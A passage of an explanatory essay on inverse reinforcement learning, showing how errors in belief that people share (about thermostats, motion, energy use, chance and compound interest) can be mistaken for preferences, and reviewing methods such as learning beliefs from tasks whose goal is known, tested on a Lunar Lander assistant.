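The result depends on what people believe they control. If someone believed that dancing brings rain, how often she danced would show how much she wanted rain. An analyst who assumed the dancer knew that dancing doesn't bring rain would conclude that she liked dancing.

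A misfit can appear even where the reward is not identified. Rolland and colleagues also studied a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. Its 400 situations and 20 actions give 8,000 equations. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the choices could still violate the remaining 7,448 equations.

### Free beliefs use up the surplus

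All these leftover equations depend on the analyst knowing each person's beliefs. With ten situations and four actions, one person's beliefs contain 360 free numbers, nine for each pair of situation and action. That is far more than the 21 equations left over from two people's choices.

Counting unknowns doesn't prove that they can absorb every misfit, since some might have no effect. But if everyone's beliefs are free, one common reward really can fit any group of people whatsoever. Choose any situation and call it the prize. Suppose that everyone gets a reward of K for being there and nothing anywhere else, whatever they do. Then suppose that person i, in situation s, believes that action a leads to the prize with probability

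1 + log πᵢ(a|s) / (βK)

and otherwise leads to one particular other situation. The logarithm is negative or zero, so this is a proper probability as long as K is large enough. With βK equal to 10, someone who takes an action half the time must believe that it leads to the prize with probability 0.93, and someone who takes it a tenth of the time must believe 0.77. The difference in belief times 10 is 1.6, which is exactly the difference between the logarithms of the two frequencies.

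This explains everything people do by what they expect, whereas the trivial reward, the logarithm of each action's probability, explains it by what they like. An analyst who allows any expectations and any preferences will never see a poor fit.

The case between known beliefs and free ones is more hopeful. Suppose the analyst knows how each person's beliefs differ from the average but knows nothing about the shared displacement D. Then D adds 360 unknowns, however many people there are, and the common reward adds 39, leaving out the constant. Each person contributes 30 known numbers, so with 14 people there are 420 known numbers and 399 unknowns. This is only a count, and it would work only if the 14 people valued later situations in sufficiently different ways. The analyst would also need to know how each person deviates from the average on all 360 probabilities, which is a lot to know.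 Still, adding people can help here, whereas it couldn't with the remedy.

### A misfit does not name its cause

In the clinic example, the analyst sees log-odds of 1 and −2 and finds that no common reward fits. A shared error about the queue could explain these choices, but other explanations fit them just as well.

| Explanation | Believed chance of being seen | Value of queueing to her | Value of queueing to him | Multiplier on log-odds |
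| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They share an error about the queue | 0.5 | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| He dislikes queueing more than she does | 0.2 | −1 | −2.8 | 1 |
| They choose more carefully here than they do about the remedy | 0.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 2.5 |

The three explanations predict different effects if the clinic put up a sign saying that it sees one person in five. Under the shared error, she would then queue on 12% of evenings and he on 4%. Under the other two, they already know the odds, so the sign would not change how often they queue.

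A third person could help with the second row. Suppose a neighbour thinks the injection works 70% of the time, so being seen is worth 7 to him. A shared error predicts that his log-odds will be −4 + 0.5 × 7 = −0.5. If tastes varied instead, his log-odds could be anything, and −0.5 would be a coincidence. If twenty neighbours all fell on the same line, it would be hard to believe that varying tastes were the explanation, unless people who doubt the injection also tend to hate queues.

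The neighbours would not help with the third row. If being seen is worth g to someone, a shared error gives log-odds of −4 + 0.5g, and more careful choice gives 2.5 × (−1.6 + 0.2g), which is equal. The analyst could not tell the two explanations apart by observing more people who differ only in what they think of the injection, and would need other evidence of how carefully people choose when deciding whether to queue.

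People's choices could also vary according to rules other than soft-optimal choice. Rolland and colleagues show that their results carry over to a wider family of such rules, but leave open whether any of them describes real people better. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantees to cases where the learner is wrong about how noisy the experts are, but with an extra error that grows the further the experts are from choosing optimally.

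Poor planning usually has the opposite effect, because people who neglect the future respond less to differences in what lies ahead. Suppose the clinic really sees half of those who queue, but both people believe it sees one in five. The analyst expects their log-odds to differ by 3, but they differ by only 1.2. Two people who knew the real chance but valued anything more than one step away at only 40% of its worth would also differ by 1.2.

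Poor planning can also hide a shared error. If the clinic sees one in five, and the two people believe it sees half but are short-sighted in this way, their log-odds differ by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The analyst expected this difference from well-informed people who plan properly, so the fit is perfect and the analyst has no reason to suspect either mistake. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out a shared error, even when the people in the sample value later situations very differently.

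*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of inconsistent planning. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. The person deciding whether to join discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. If an analyst assumes that she plans consistently and doesn't enjoy buying memberships, no reward function explains her behavior. But someone who planned consistently and found out only on arrival that the gym was unbearably crowded would do the same thing.

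### When the world changes but beliefs do not

Cao et al. and Rolland et al. consider experts in different real environments. An analyst might therefore hope to avoid the problem of unknown beliefs by watching people in two places, or before and after a change. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a form of this approach in which a learner observes behaviour in several environments and, in the strongest version, chooses them. In a simple maze, this approach did much better than methods using a single environment.

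The theorems assume that the expert knows about each change and responds to it optimally. Suppose instead that the dynamics change but people's beliefs stay the same, so their policy does too. The analyst uses the real dynamics as beliefs in both environments and looks for one reward that explains both records. Because the two policies are identical, the terms log π cancel when the analyst equates the two rewards, which leaves the equation that defines a value-distinguishing pair. If the environments differ enough to satisfy that definition, the only solution is for the values to be the same in every situation. The reward must then be

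r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + a constant

This is the trivial reward again. Here it fits perfectly and is the only reward that fits, so the analyst hasn't chosen it for convenience. The answer is unique, as the theorem guarantees, but it assigns no value to consequences.

At the clinic, suppose that the nurse sees 80% of those who queue on Sundays and 20% on other days, but the woman believes one half every day. She queues on 73% of evenings regardless. An analyst who has only her clinic record, and writes v for the value of being seen and k for the value of queueing, gets

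k + 0.2v = 1

k + 0.8v = 1

The solution is v = 0 and k = 1. The analyst concludes that she doesn't care whether the nurse sees her and that she enjoys standing in line.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests easy ways to vary an environment, such as changing the friction of objects in a robotics laboratory or the road conditions in a driving simulator. A driver who hasn't noticed the simulated ice will take the bends as fast as she did on a dry road. A learner that assumed she had noticed would treat her speed as evidence that she cares little about skidding.

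Pooling people's records can expose this kind of mistake. The man at the clinic also ignores the day of the week, and his log-odds are −2 every evening. On their own, his choices are also fit perfectly by v = 0 and k = −2. But if neither of them cared about being seen, their different opinions of the injection couldn't affect their choices, so two people with the same reward would queue equally often. She queues on 73% of evenings and he queues on 12%, so no common reward fits both of them on both kinds of day.

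## How widely physical and statistical misconceptions are shared

How often shared errors mislead an observer depends on how much of people's error is shared. To measure the shared part, researchers have to compare what people believe on average with the truth. They have done this for some beliefs about moving objects, household machines and chance.

### Balls and tubes

When a ball rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table, nothing pushes it sideways any more, so it travels in a straight line. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects in several situations. Over half the students, including many who had taken physics courses, had misconceptions about motion. Many thought an object would follow a curved path even with no force acting on it.

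In this study and several later ones, an average of about 36% of the paths people drew for such tubes were curved. The figure was 49% among people with no formal physics education. People make similar mistakes about falling objects. A bomb dropped from a moving plane keeps the plane's forward speed as it falls, but many people expect it to fall straight down.

People who wrongly expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube all err in the direction of the tube's bend, so their errors don't cancel out. Suppose people play a game in which they roll a ball through a curved tube at a target, and 36% of them expect the ball to land 50 cm to the left of where it really goes, while the rest predict its path correctly. The 36% adjust their aim for the curve they expect, so their balls land 50 cm to the right of the target.

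The average belief is wrong by 0.36 × 50 = 18 cm. An analyst who knows how each player's belief differs from the average, but assumes the average is right, will conclude that every player wanted to hit a spot 18 cm to the right of the target. This includes the 64% who hit the target, because the analyst thinks they expected their balls to land 18 cm further right than they did.

This assumes that people act on the beliefs they express in their drawings, which they may not. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, asked people to pick the correct path among wrong ones, either in still pictures or while watching the ball move. Adults did better when they saw the motion. People also tend to answer correctly when told that the tube is a garden hose and the ball is water. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) found it "somewhat paradoxical" that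 people might perceive mechanical forces and still reason about them so badly.

But seeing the motion doesn't always help. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) ran five experiments on throwing, which most people have practised a lot. In the paper-and-pencil tests, up to half of the participants believed that a ball goes on speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand. When participants judged animations instead, they made the same error for balls thrown at shallow angles and accepted some very odd trajectories as natural.

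Someone who believes this might still throw accurately because she has learned from practice. An analyst who treated her written answers as her believed dynamics would then wrongly conclude from her accurate throws that she had been trying to miss. Inferring her values requires knowing the beliefs that guide her actions, which a questionnaire may not measure.

Age and schooling have mixed effects. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, but the school-aged children did worse. So the error doesn't simply fade as people see more of the world. Physics courses don't reliably remove it. McCloskey later reported that students often reinterpret what they hear in class to fit the theory they already have.

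Psychologists disagree about whether these mistakes amount to a theory. McCloskey thought that people hold different forms of one basic theory, similar to fourteenth-century physics. If so, an analyst could in principle write down one false physics and use it for everything people do. Andrea diSessa argued that people have a loose collection of intuitions, each prompted by the look of a particular problem. The hose result seems to favour this view. If it is right, people may be wrong about the tube and right about the hose, and the analyst would have to measure the error separately in each situation.

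### Thermostats

Household machines are a better test of whether misconceptions affect behaviour, because people use them every day and their choices leave a record. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes and found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the *feedback theory*, which is roughly correct, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting doesn't heat the room faster. In the *valve theory*, the thermostat works like a tap, and turning it up makes the heat come out faster.

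A woman wants her cold house to be 68°F. She holds the valve theory, the belief that a higher setting heats a house faster, so she turns the thermostat to 85°F and turns it down half an hour later. An observer who assumes that she understands her thermostat will infer that she wanted the house to be 85°F and then changed her preference.

Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. He had no national survey to go on, and the evidence behind the estimate is thin:

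| People asked | Evidence of the valve theory |
| --- | --- |
| 12 people in Michigan, in detailed interviews | 2 gave the full theory and at least 3 more gave part of it |
| Residents of 38 new houses in rural Wales | 62% said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house to the desired level sooner |
| 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts | 24% to 46% would set it above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked just before |

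If an earlier question about a similar device can nearly double the number of students who answer wrongly, some of them probably didn't have a settled belief. Kempton himself suspected that most people hold a mixture of the two theories.

Kempton also had hourly thermostat records from 26 townhouses in New Jersey. In one house, the setting changed at regular times, such as in the morning and around dinner. In another, somebody changed it almost every hour that anyone was awake, and the settings ranged from 61°F to 85°F over two years. Kempton suggested that the second household held the valve theory, but he couldn't interview its members, and he admitted that they might have been arguing about the temperature. The record could therefore reflect a false belief or two people with different tastes.

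More recent British work suggests that the same problem isn't confined to the United States. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* describes people with distinct and inaccurate ideas about how their heating works. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of radiator settings from 47 flats and found that 24.5% of the households rarely or never touched the controls. An observer gets no evidence about which theory someone holds if she never touches the controls.

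A person's values can also hide a false belief by keeping them from acting on it. One of Kempton's interviewees, a well-educated man called Bill, was sure that a high thermostat setting would heat his house faster. But he had what he called a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful, and that he ought to choose a comfortable setting and put up with the cold until the house warmed up. When he followed his conscience, he used the thermostat exactly as someone with the feedback theory would. An observer who assumed that he understood the thermostat would then predict his behaviour correctly, but would miss both his false belief and his moral objection to acting on it.

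The valve theory can also lead people to do sensible things. A person who has just come in from the cold still feels chilly when the air reaches the right temperature, because her clothes and the walls are cold. She would be more comfortable if the air were warmer than that for a while. So part of what looks like a mistake about the furnace may be a preference for warmer air, and an analyst who attributed all of it to the valve theory would overcorrect.

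### Electricity

Almost everyone misjudges electricity use to some degree, whereas only some people hold the misconceptions described so far. Attari, DeKay and colleagues (2010), in *Public perceptions of energy consumption and savings*, asked 505 people in a national online survey about household, transport and recycling activities. For a sample of 15 activities, people underestimated the energy used or saved by a factor of 2.8 on average. They slightly overestimated the activities that use little energy and greatly underestimated those that use a lot.

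Suppose that drying a load of laundry uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours and a woman thinks it uses 1. She would pay 28 cents to avoid using a kilowatt-hour, so she hangs her washing outside whenever she would pay less than 28 cents to avoid the trouble. An observer who assumes that she knows the true figure will divide 28 by 2.8 and conclude that she values saving a kilowatt-hour at 10 cents, about a third of its actual value to her.

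Now suppose she thinks a lamp uses twice as much electricity as it does. The observer would infer from the trouble she takes to switch it off that she values a kilowatt-hour at 56 cents. An observer who assumed that she values every kilowatt-hour equally would notice that 56 cents doesn't match the earlier 10, much as the analyst at the clinic noticed that no common reward fitted. But an observer who could give each activity its own value would conclude that she dislikes hanging up laundry and enjoys turning off lights.

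Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, reviewed 14 studies and found the same pattern in several of them, despite different methods. The size of the error is much less certain. Attari and colleagues had told people that a 100-watt light bulb uses 100 units of energy in an hour. In a follow-up study that the review describes, different people got different devices for comparison, and their guesses changed enormously:

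| Device given for comparison | Median guess for central air conditioning (really 3,500 watts) | Median guess for a clothes dryer (really 3,400 watts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-watt flashlight bulb | 150 | 100 |
| 100-watt light bulb | 800 | 500 |
| 9,000-watt electric furnace | 6,000 | 1,000 |

People always underestimated the dryer, but with the furnace, their underestimate of air conditioning became an overestimate. The factor of 2.8 therefore depends partly on how the question was asked. Some people may have a decent sense of which machines use more electricity but be bad at putting it into watts. That kind of error wouldn't affect whether they hang up their washing, so an analyst who corrected for it would introduce a mistake.

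There is also a statistical reason to expect this pattern. If people's guesses are only loosely related to the truth, they will tend to be too low for the appliances that use the most energy and too high for those that use the least. Lesic and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the guesses are only loosely related to the truth. Most of the studies compared people's guesses with general figures for each appliance, so someone who seemed wrong about dryers might have been right about her own unusually efficient one.

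Attari and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers, and people with stronger environmental attitudes, made more accurate energy estimates. Another study in the review confirmed the result for skill with numbers but not for attitudes. If attitudes do matter, pooling is harder, because people who know more about energy also want different things from people who know less.

Most people in the survey also said that the best way to save energy was to use things less, for example by turning off lights, while experts recommend buying more efficient appliances. Turning off a light is free, so an observer might conclude that people hate spending money on appliances, and some probably do. Similarly, drivers often seem unwilling to pay much for better fuel economy, and a natural explanation is that they are impatient and care little about future savings. McGowan, Denny and Lunn (2023),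 in *Looking beyond time preference*, ran an experiment on other possible causes, including that people underestimate the savings.

### Streaks

People who commit the *gambler's fallacy* expect random outcomes to balance out quickly. After four heads in a row they think tails is due, although a fair coin is still equally likely to land either way. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this error in decisions people make at work. Someone who thinks good cases rarely come in a row will expect the next case to be weaker after approving one, and may judge it more harshly.

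American asylum judges receive their cases in roughly random order, so whether one applicant deserves asylum has nothing to do with the previous applicant. Chen and colleagues estimate that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. They also estimate that 2% of decisions would have gone the other way if not for the order of the cases. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had just called one, even when the pitches were in exactly the same place. The effect was more than twice as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

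The third group were loan officers in India, who reviewed loan files in an experiment. When they received flat pay, the order of the files changed up to 9% of decisions among officers who didn't approve or reject nearly everything. The effect was much weaker when their pay depended more on getting the decisions right. It was also weaker among more experienced judges and loan officers.

These figures are average effects, so we can't tell from them what share of people commit the fallacy. The average shift would be 3.3 points if every judge shifted by that much, or if a tenth of them shifted by 33 and the rest didn't shift at all. In a representative survey of more than a thousand German adults, almost a third had a systematically biased view of probability. But the questions covered two opposite errors, the gambler's fallacy (expecting a streak to end) and the hot-hand fallacy (expecting it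 to continue). When some people make one error and some make the other, their errors partly cancel, so the shared error is smaller than you'd expect from the number of people who are wrong.

An observer who assumed that judges understand chance would have to attribute their behaviour to what they want. A change of 3.3 percentage points is a difference of 0.13 in log-odds for a judge who grants asylum about half the time. The observer would infer that she gets a small reward for not making the same decision twice in a row, and might suppose that she has a quota in mind, wants to seem fair, or dislikes being harsh to two people in a row.

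Chen and colleagues tested explanations like these. If an umpire were making up for a doubtful call, the effect should fade when the previous call was obvious and correct, but it was just as strong or stronger. If a judge were following a quota, only the number of her recent approvals should matter, but their order mattered too. The loan officers knew their decisions wouldn't affect any real loans and that they were paid only for accuracy, so they had no reason to be fair to the applicants.

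They couldn't rule out a *contrast effect*, in which an ordinary case looks worse because it comes after a good one. Someone with the gambler's fallacy expects a weaker case before she sees it, while someone subject to a contrast effect underrates it after seeing it. Both mistakes lead to the same decisions, so which one she is making matters less to someone who wants to know her values than to someone who wants to correct her.

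### Compound growth

Many people underestimate how much savings grow when the interest earns interest too. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $7,600 after 30 years. Someone who ignores compounding and counts only $70 of interest a year will expect $3,100.

Suppose she would be equally happy to spend the $1,000 today or to have $3,100 in 30 years. That makes her discount rate, the rate at which she marks down future money, about 3.8% a year. An observer who thinks she expects $7,600 will calculate 7%. The observer mistakes her arithmetic error for impatience, and might then advise her to save less than she would want to if she knew how much her savings would grow. The same error makes long-term debts look cheaper than they are, so she may borrow more, which also looks like impatience.

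This error always gives too low an answer, because it leaves out the interest on interest. Levy and Tasoff measured it in a representative American sample and estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding completely. The rest varied in how much they accounted for it.

Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less*, studied 17 biases, including errors of belief and unusual preferences, in a nationally representative panel. Most people had several, but people differed widely, and those with one bias were more likely to have others. This makes it hard to find an error-free person in a sample to use as a comparison, although an expert may be free of the particular error that matters.

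Nearly all the people in these studies lived in the United States or Europe. The Indian loan officers are the main exception. Errors shared by people in a few rich countries may not be universal.

### What studies of variation leave out

The large literature on how beliefs differ from person to person is a poor place to look for an error that everyone shares, because the usual methods remove that error at the first step.

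In *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American adults in July 2025 and about 1,000 in January 2026, including 600 from the first survey. They asked about ten things that matter for saving and investment, such as stock returns, inflation, wages, losing a job and living to 75. Three common factors account for 53% of the variation in the answers. One covers stocks and house prices, another interest rates and inflation, and the third work and life expectancy.

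The word "common" is misleading here, because a common factor makes several of a person's answers go up or down together relative to other people's answers. For example, someone who expects more from the stock market than her neighbours do also tends to expect more from house prices. The factor describes how people differ, not whether they are all too optimistic.

To find the factors, Choukhmane and Earnest standardize each expectation. If xᵢ is person i's answer, x̄ is the average answer and s is the standard deviation, the analysis uses

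zᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / s

Suppose everyone added 5 percentage points to their expected stock return. Both xᵢ and x̄ would rise by 5, so zᵢ, the three factors and the 53% would stay the same. If everyone's answer doubled, s would double too, and zᵢ, the factors and the 53% would again stay the same. A factor analysis therefore can't detect either form of shared error from the cold remedy example.

The survey does contain the averages. For example, people expected the stock market to return 12.3% a year over the next 20 years. But nobody knows what the market will return, so the average can't show how large the shared error is. The average is also somewhat unreliable, because asking people for a single number tends to push their answers up. This would distort any measurement of the shared error, though Choukhmane and Earnest note that it does little harm to a study of correlations as long as it affects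 everyone about equally.

They then model how people with these beliefs would save, invest and buy homes over their lives. They explicitly assume that the population is right on average, which sets the shared error to zero. In the model, people with varied beliefs lose the equivalent of 5.3% of their lifetime consumption, compared with everyone holding correct beliefs. This figure excludes any loss from errors that everyone shares.

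In the model, shared errors could also offset each other and so go unnoticed. A person who is too optimistic about her income spends too much, and a person who overestimates how long she will live spends too little. Someone who makes both mistakes may spend about the right amount. If everyone made both, an observer who assumed that people were well informed would get their taste for saving roughly right, but only by luck. If a government campaign then corrected people's beliefs about how long they will live, they would spend more, and the observer would think they had become less patient.

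Even the differences between people are hard to measure. When the same people answered the question about stocks twice in one session, their two answers correlated at only 0.52 in one round of the survey and 0.55 in the other. Much of the difference between people's answers in a single survey is therefore noise, which makes pooling harder.

### Why experience may not help

Choukhmane and Earnest suggest that people may gradually correct the combinations of errors that hurt them most, through experience or by learning from others. This is plausible, and the more experienced judges showed less of the gambler's fallacy. But experience corrects a belief only if the person is willing to consider the right explanation.

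Esponda and Pouzo (2016) study people who learn with a wrong model. Each person has a set of possible explanations in mind and learns from experience which of them fits best. If the true explanation isn't in the set, she can't find it however long she looks. Instead, under suitable conditions, she settles on whichever explanation θ has the smallest value of

K(θ) = Σ π(a) Σ p(y|a) log [ p(y|a) / b(y|a,θ) ]

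Here π(a) is how often she takes action a, p(y|a) is the real probability that outcome y follows, and b(y|a,θ) is the probability of that outcome under explanation θ. The logarithm measures how badly the explanation fits. Each action is weighted by how often she takes it, so what she learns depends on what she does, which depends on what she believes. When her actions and beliefs agree, she has no reason to change either.

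Suppose a herbal tea does nothing for colds. A woman with a cold rates how severe her symptoms are each evening. One evening in four, at random, the rating is 8, and on the others it is 4, so the average is 5. The tea tastes awful, so she drinks it only on the bad evenings. Her rating falls from 8 to an average of 5 the evening after she drinks the tea, and rises from 4 to an average of 5 the evening after she goes without it.

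She never considers that bad evenings tend to be followed by better ones anyway. In every explanation she considers, the change depends only on the tea. The best of these is that her symptoms fall by 3 points with the tea and rise by 1 without it, so she concludes that the tea makes a 4-point difference. Another hundred colds will only make her more certain. If she tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to drink the tea, she would find no difference, but she has no reason to do that with something that seems to work.

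This is a problem for pooling. Other people might start with different opinions about the tea, but if they think about it in the same way and save it for their bad evenings, they will all come to believe in the same 4 points. Experience will have replaced the differences an analyst could have used with a shared error.

The valve theory survives in a similar way. A woman who turns the dial to 85 finds that the house warms up, as she expected. It would have reached 68 just as quickly if she had set it to 68, but she can't try both on the same evening. She also notices that higher settings use more fuel, as the valve theory predicts. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to convince their husband or wife that turning up the thermostat doesn't heat the house any faster.

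## Watching people in tasks whose goal is known

An analyst can find a mistake that everybody makes by watching people pursue a goal the analyst already knows. Suppose a player rolls balls through a curved tube at a target, and the analyst pays her for each hit, but her balls keep landing 50 cm to the right. The analyst knows she wanted to hit the target, so the player presumably expects each ball to land 50 cm to the left of where it does. The analyst can find this mistake even if every player makes it, because the method compares each player's rolls with the target, not with other players' rolls.

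Afterwards she secretly picks her own target. Her ball lands on a red square. An analyst who assumed she understood tubes would conclude that she wanted red, but one who had watched the first game would look 50 cm to the left, find a blue square, and conclude that she wanted blue.

Knowing people's goal lets an analyst infer their beliefs from their choices. If the analyst of the cold remedy had known how much the two people valued waking up well and how much they disliked the taste, their choices would have revealed their beliefs, including the shared error of 0.3.

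### Fitting beliefs to known rewards

Reddy and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for tasks with many steps. It first uses tasks with known rewards to learn what a person believes, then uses those beliefs to work out what she wants in other tasks. They assume that her beliefs stay the same while the analyst is watching, and that the analyst knows the real dynamics or can learn them separately.

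For each known task i, the person's values must satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Qᵢ(s,a) = Σ b(s′|s,a) [ Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + β Vᵢ(s′) ]

The reward Rᵢ is inside the sum because in these tasks it can depend on where she ends up. Each task has its own Q, but all of them share the same beliefs b. The algorithm looks for the b and the Qs that make her recorded actions most likely while obeying this equation. In practice it allows small violations at a cost, by minimizing

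−Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s,a)²

where δᵢ is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation and ρ sets the cost of a gap. The first term favours values that explain her actions. Without the second term, b could be anything, because nothing would connect those values to her beliefs.

With only one task, some set of beliefs can explain almost any behaviour. Suppose the task is to reach a flag, and a player moves away from it nine times out of ten. The analyst could explain this by assuming she believes that moving away reaches the flag with probability 0.99 and moving towards it does so with probability 0.77. If being at the flag is worth 10 to her after discounting, these beliefs fit her behaviour exactly. This is the same construction that let free beliefs fit any group of people.

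If the flag is put somewhere else, neither move leads to it under those beliefs, so she should have no preference between the two. If she moves away from the new flag just as consistently, the analyst needs to find beliefs that explain both records, such as thinking that the left button moves her right and the right button moves her left. This is why Reddy and colleagues train on several tasks.

They also tried restricting the beliefs themselves:

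b(s′|s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a*) f(a*|s,a)

Here p is the real dynamics, and f(a*|s,a) is the probability that someone who takes action a wants what action a* really does. The person can be wrong about which action does what, but she can only expect results that some action really produces. This can describe someone who has mixed up her buttons, but not the dancer who thinks that dancing brings rain, because no action makes rain more likely.

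Even unlimited tasks can leave some beliefs undetermined. Suppose one woman has a discount factor of 0.9 and beliefs b. Another has a discount factor of 0.95 and the same beliefs, except that she thinks each action has a 53% chance of doing nothing and leaving her where she is. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, the two women behave identically in every task. Writing V′ for the second woman's values,

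Q′(s,a) = r(s,a) + 0.45 Σ b(s′|s,a) V′(s′) + 0.5 V′(s)

The solution is V′ = 2V, which makes Q′(s,a) equal to Q(s,a) + V(s). Every action in a situation gains the same amount, so her choices don't change. She is less confident that her actions will work, but she also sees twice as much difference in value between situations.

Therefore, an analyst who didn't know how patient she was couldn't tell whether she thought the world responded slowly. Rawat and Rust likewise say that even when the reward is known, identifying beliefs requires reasonable restrictions on what those beliefs can be.

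### Simulated people with scrambled buttons

Reddy and colleagues first tested their algorithm on simulated users moving around a grid of 49 squares. Each square could be the target, which gave 49 tasks. The algorithm saw 1,000 attempts at each task it trained on. One user had the four movement buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. Another had them mixed up differently in different places, so that "left" might move him down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half.

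The learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The mix-up that was the same everywhere was much easier to learn than the one that varied from place to place. The restriction on beliefs helped with the first, but only sometimes with the second. If people's mistakes about motion depend on how each problem looks, as diSessa thought, they are more like the second, harder case.

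In another simulation, the user steered a dot with arrow keys. The keys changed the dot's speed gradually, but he thought they set it directly, so that the dot would stop when he let go. He kept overshooting the target and swinging back. The algorithm correctly inferred that he assumed the dot had no inertia.

The test of reward recovery used the grid and the user whose buttons were mixed up in the same way everywhere. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that he knew what the buttons did, failed to learn his reward. When the same method used his beliefs about the buttons, inferred from tasks whose goal was known, it recovered his reward accurately.

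Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant of the method by Herman and colleagues that learns the reward and the beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as one would expect from the general proof that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes. The test favoured transfer, though, because the simulated user had exactly the same false beliefs in both kinds of task.

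### Landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible flag positions was a separate task. Each player made 9 to 18 practice attempts, then tried each task five times without help and five times with help, in an order that varied between players.

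The assistant could help without knowing where the player was trying to land. When she pressed a button, it used the learned beliefs to work out where she expected the craft to go next. It then chose the action that would actually take the craft there, or as near as possible.

With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated their agreement with statements about the game, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

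| Statement | Average without help | Average with help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first row suggests that the players knew the goal even when they kept missing it, as the method requires.

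Without help, the players flew as if gravity were weaker than it was. Their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did, with the craft moving more gently and the player having more time to brake.

The players all seem to have made this mistake. Some had help before the algorithm had any of their own unassisted play to learn from, so Reddy and colleagues trained the model for each of these players on the pooled play of everyone before her. When she had finished, they trained a new model on her play alone and found that it was the same as the one they had used to help her.

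Comparing these players would not have helped an analyst who didn't know their goal, because they all misunderstood the game's physics in the same way. An analyst who assumed that they understood the physics might have concluded that they liked hitting the ground. Knowing that they wanted to land safely was enough to reveal the misunderstanding, even from one player's record.

The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm had few beliefs to choose from. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and represented a player's beliefs as probabilities over them. They found that game speed mattered most, then compared a list of speeds while keeping every other setting at its real value. The algorithm could easily have assigned the same speed to players whose beliefs differed slightly.

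### Was the game too fast for them?

Perhaps the players knew how fast the game ran but couldn't keep up. Someone who reacts late in a fast game fires the thrusters at about the moment that would have been right in a slower one. Reddy and colleagues mention an earlier method for brain-machine interfaces that assumes people act on delayed feedback, but their own method doesn't account for this delay.

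They also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but find them too hard to plan with, so they plan with a simpler version. Impatience is another possibility. In the example of the two women, an analyst who wrongly assumed the first had a discount factor of 0.95 would conclude that she thought her actions often did nothing. Similarly, a player who cared less about later steps than the analyst assumed might seem to think the game was slow.

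The assistant's success doesn't show whether players misjudged gravity or reacted too slowly, because the assistant cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help in either case. Players performed 18 actions a minute without help and 84 with it, so they were physically able to act faster than they first did. But they may still have needed more time to decide what to do.

An experimenter could pause the game after every step to find out whether a player brakes too late because they react slowly or because they underestimate gravity. With unlimited time to choose, a player who only reacts slowly should start to land safely, while one who underestimates gravity should keep braking too late.

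The answer matters when the analyst turns to a decision that isn't rushed. Suppose the player also chooses how much fuel to load. If she thinks gravity is weak, she'll load less than she would if she knew better, and the analyst should allow for that. If she is only slow with the thrusters, the amount she loads reflects what she wants, and the same allowance would make the analyst overestimate it.

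### Learning how a person plans

An analyst who can't tell false beliefs from poor planning might try to learn a person's whole way of turning goals into actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were overconfident, meaning they overestimated the chance of a move's most likely result.

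Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's actions from a map and a reward. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for some of the maps. Once the network had learned how the agent planned, they kept it fixed and searched for the rewards on the other maps that would make its predictions match the agent's behaviour.

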